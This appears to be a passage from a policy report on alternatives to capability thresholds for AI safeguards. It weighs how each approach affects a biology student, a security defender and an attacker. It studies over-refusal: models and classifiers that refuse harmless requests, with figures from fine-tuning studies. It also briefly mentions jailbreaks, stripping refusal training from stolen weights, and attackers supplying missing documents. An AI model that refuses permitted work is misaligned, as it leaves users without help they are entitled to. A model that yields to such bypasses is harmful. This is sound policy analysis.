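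Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers use very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice of baseline affects whether the security defender gets her exploit. She gets it as soon as open-weight models can write it if the baseline is whatever anyone can get today, but she may stay blocked under a 2021 baseline, even if many other models would help her.

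Under a moving baseline, small increases in risk add up. If each new model may add 10 percent to the risk posed by the one before, five models in a row can pass the test while the total risk rises by 61 percent. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. Competition makes it worse, because once one company loosens its safeguards, every other company can argue that loosening its own adds little risk.

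Anthropic has tried to make this argument harder to use. If it concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how much the comparison influenced the decision, and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve it. These rules make the ratchet more visible but don't stop it.

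A developer could use a fixed baseline to measure how far total risk has risen since, say, 2023, and a moving baseline to check whether a particular refusal still keeps attackers from getting anything they couldn't get elsewhere. The developer could then stop blocking an exploit that every open model can write, without claiming that the world is as safe as it was in 2023.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. Google DeepMind already requires one for some releases, and Anthropic recommends a similar approach for the whole industry.

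The context in which a model is used could make a large difference to what it refuses. A developer might argue that a product for a security company is safe because the company has checked its staff and keeps records of everything they do. A defender at that company could then get an exploit that the public version of the same model would still refuse to write. But a developer could also choose broader refusals, since it is easier to argue that a model is safe because it blocks nearly all biology than to show that its classifier can distinguish coursework from weapons research.

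OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies safety cases to training runs, so it has no direct effect on what users can ask. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes some useful checks in the process. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. A similar process for product releases could help users if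 the dissenting employee also had to look for harmless requests that the safeguards block.

Critics can object that the company still writes and judges its own case. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts as they had before. This is their side of a dispute, but a dissent report is worth little if its author fears being fired. Outside review would answer the objection better. Anthropic requires it for some of its Risk Reports and lets the reviewers publish their disagreements, although the company selects the reviewers, with the trust's approval.

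### Rules about uses

The European Union's AI Act imposes strict requirements on uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, marking exams and running critical infrastructure. Any risk that remains in these systems must be one the provider can judge acceptable. A system that marks the biology student's exam is high-risk, while a chatbot that helps the student revise normally isn't, even if the chatbot is far more capable.

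Use-based rules can cover harms that capability thresholds miss, such as a weak model unfairly rejecting job applicants. Ziosi and colleagues consider capability-based criteria poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights. Use-based rules also do not apply to most ordinary conversations, so they should cause few refusals.

Safeguards based on intended use are much less effective against an attacker, who won't declare that a request is for a weapon. A company that sells a general-purpose model also often doesn't know what its customers are doing with it. The EU therefore has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it identifies partly by the amount of computation used to train them. In the United States, Lehane (2026), writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability.

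Developers could still loosen safeguards based on a customer's purpose. If a company builds a tool that only finds and fixes flaws in its own software, it can describe that use in a contract and accept responsibility for it. The developer can then allow requests that it would block in a public chatbot. This approach helps a defender at a large company more than a freelancer, and it works only if the developer checks that the customer keeps to the agreed use.

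### Limits on over-refusal

A two-sided commitment would set targets for both dangerous and harmless requests. xAI already limits how often its models may answer restricted queries about weapons. A developer could also promise to refuse fewer than, say, 1 in 100 harmless biology questions. This is technically feasible, since Sharma and colleagues designed their 2025 classifiers around limits on false alarms.

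Anthropic's experience with jailbreaks suggests that a public target for over-refusal might work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that jailbreak resistance would probably have stayed low if the company's commitment hadn't got many departments to cooperate on it. Their work included handling complaints about false positives and deciding which customers should get exemptions. An over-refusal target could give the people handling those complaints more influence.

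A strict cap on the share of harmless requests a developer may block could also weaken protection. For example, a classifier might block 95 percent of harmful requests and 20 percent of harmless ones in a difficult test. If the cap is 10 percent and the classifier gets no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, it would block only about 89 percent of the harmful ones. An attacker's chance of getting through on a single attempt would more than double, from 5 percent to about 11 percent.

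A developer could also meet the cap without helping the people who need it most. It could classify fewer requests as harmless, or average the rate across all its users so that a high rate among virologists barely affected the result. Karnofsky similarly notes that people may follow rigid commitments to the letter while ignoring their purpose.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by publishing its over-refusal rate for each field, with outside specialists deciding which requests were harmless. If it missed a target, it would have to explain why and say when it expected to improve. Anthropic could still have launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, but it would have had to publish the over-refusal rate and a date for reducing it. It could include these figures in its Risk Reports, which already weigh benefits against risks.

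This would help the biology student most. The defender would benefit when she asked for help with routine work, but her exploit request wouldn't count as an over-refusal if the policy was meant to block it. Her problem would show up only if the developer also published how often it blocks dual-use requests from legitimate professionals.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can filter documents about weapons out of the training data so that the model never learns what is in them. People then can't extract that knowledge with a jailbreak, or by stealing the model's weights and removing its training to refuse. Filtering is especially attractive for open-weight models, because their developers can't force people to run a classifier on their own computers.

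Filtering training data also works well with capability thresholds. Removing the knowledge could keep a model below the threshold, which training it to refuse can't do. The developer could then release the model without a strict filter on its use.

Leaving knowledge out of a model harms people who need it. A vaccine researcher might get a confident wrong answer, which is worse than a refusal. Verifying her identity wouldn't help because the model doesn't have the knowledge, so the developer would have to train a second model for approved scientists.

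Filtering may also fail to remove the abilities that worry developers most. Fable 5's underlying model succeeded at a virus-design task it had never trained for, which suggests that some dangerous skills come from general knowledge of biology. A developer can't remove that knowledge without making the model useless to students. An attacker can also give the model the missing documents or have it search for them.

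A narrow filter avoids some of these drawbacks. Very few legitimate users need instructions for turning a pathogen into a weapon and spreading it, so a developer could remove those and keep the rest of virology. The developer could still use a classifier to check documents users attach. This would make it harder to copy a known weapon, but would do less to stop a skilled team from designing a new one.

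### Training models to refuse more accurately

Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests that look harmful. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. Two of the three models then refused more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts that looked harmful rose above 20 percent. The researchers found that the models represented both kinds of prompt similarly, so training them to refuse the harmful ones also taught them to refuse the harmless ones.

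They added a stage before the safety training that pushed the two kinds of prompt apart inside the model. They report that this reduced over-refusal while keeping the safety benefits. They listed XSTest among their five tests of over-refusal but also used its 250 safe questions in the added stage, so the other four tests provide better evidence.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the refusals used to train models. Most of these refusals begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a reason. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on them refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Removing the stock phrases and keeping the reasons raised the share of XSTest's safe questions that the model answered from 39 to 71 percent. The share reached 80 percent when the reasons named the specific harmful action.

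The model's compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 percent on one test but rose from 2 to 6 percent on another. The increase may be a worthwhile trade-off for a general chatbot, but it would be worrying if the requests were about biological weapons.

These methods would help users of the leading models less. Most of Fable 5.1's over-refusals, for example, come from its classifiers, not the model itself. Developers might be able to adapt the same techniques to classifiers, which also confuse harmless and harmful requests that look alike.

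### Making developers pay for harm

Lawmakers could let developers choose their own safeguards and make them pay for the harm their models help cause. The argument for liability is that developers know more about their models than regulators do, so they are better placed to find cheap and effective protections. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects. It is less clear whether a successful jailbreak means a model is defective.

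If liability covered only harmful answers, it would probably increase refusals. Victims of an attack could sue the developer for large sums, but a student whose question was refused would have no loss worth suing over. The same imbalance between the penalties for missed cases and for false alarms leads banks to report too many transactions.

Liability also suits hacking better than pandemics. A large company can compensate a business that loses $10 million in a cyberattack. It can't pay for a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage, and once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, liability gives it no further reason to prevent an even larger one. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers would have to price a risk for which experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. Victims would also have to prove that the model made the attack possible, even though the attacker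 may also have used textbooks and several other models.

A law could reduce the pressure to block too much by giving legal protection to developers that follow an independently reviewed safety case. The reviewers could check for excessive refusals as well as weak safeguards. Developers would still have a financial reason to prevent harm, but a broad filter would not be their safest legal choice.

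### Who gets an answer

The table gives the likely results for the three people. These results are judgements based on how each approach works, since nobody has tested all the approaches on the same requests.

| Approach | Biology student | Security defender | Capable attacker | Relation to capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Gets an answer | Gets an answer or faces a check, depending on the estimated risk | Gets blocked if the estimate is high enough | Can set them, or replace them if estimates improve |
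| Marginal risk | Gets an answer, since textbooks have it | Gets an answer if other models would give one, and otherwise faces a check | Gets blocked only where this model offers something extra | Works with them |
| Safety cases | Gets an answer if the developer argues for a narrow filter | Gets an answer after a check, if the case relies on verified access | Gets blocked, or caught later by monitoring | Works with them, by testing whether the safeguards are adequate |
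| Use-based rules | Gets an answer | Gets an answer through an employer with an agreed use | Gets through by hiding the purpose | Covers different harms, so works with them |
| Limits on over-refusal | Gets an answer more often | Gets more help with routine work, but still faces a check for the exploit | Gets through slightly more often unless the classifier improves | Works with them |
| Removing training data | Gets an answer, perhaps with gaps | Gets an answer if the filter covers only biology | Gets less help, but can supply missing documents | Can keep a model below them |
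| More accurate refusals | Gets an answer | Gets more help with routine work, but still faces a check for the exploit | Gets blocked about as often as before | Works with them |
| Liability | May get blocked by a cautious developer | Faces a strict check | Gets blocked more often, at least in hacking | Could replace them, but works better with them |

Risk thresholds are the most natural replacement for capability thresholds, because the policies are meant to control risk. For now, risk estimates are too uncertain for a developer to rely on them alone. Liability could replace capability thresholds in hacking, where a company can pay for much of the damage, but it would be a poor substitute in biology. Use-based rules can't replace capability thresholds for weapons, because the people it is most important to stop will lie about how they plan to use the model.

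The remaining approaches can be combined more freely. A developer could use risk estimates to set its capability thresholds, train its models and classifiers to refuse more accurately, and publish over-refusal rates for each field. Outside reviewers could then check the safety case and those rates. The student would probably get an answer under this arrangement. Unless open models could already write her exploit, the defender would still need verified access, because none of these approaches lets a developer tell her apart from the attacker by reading the request.
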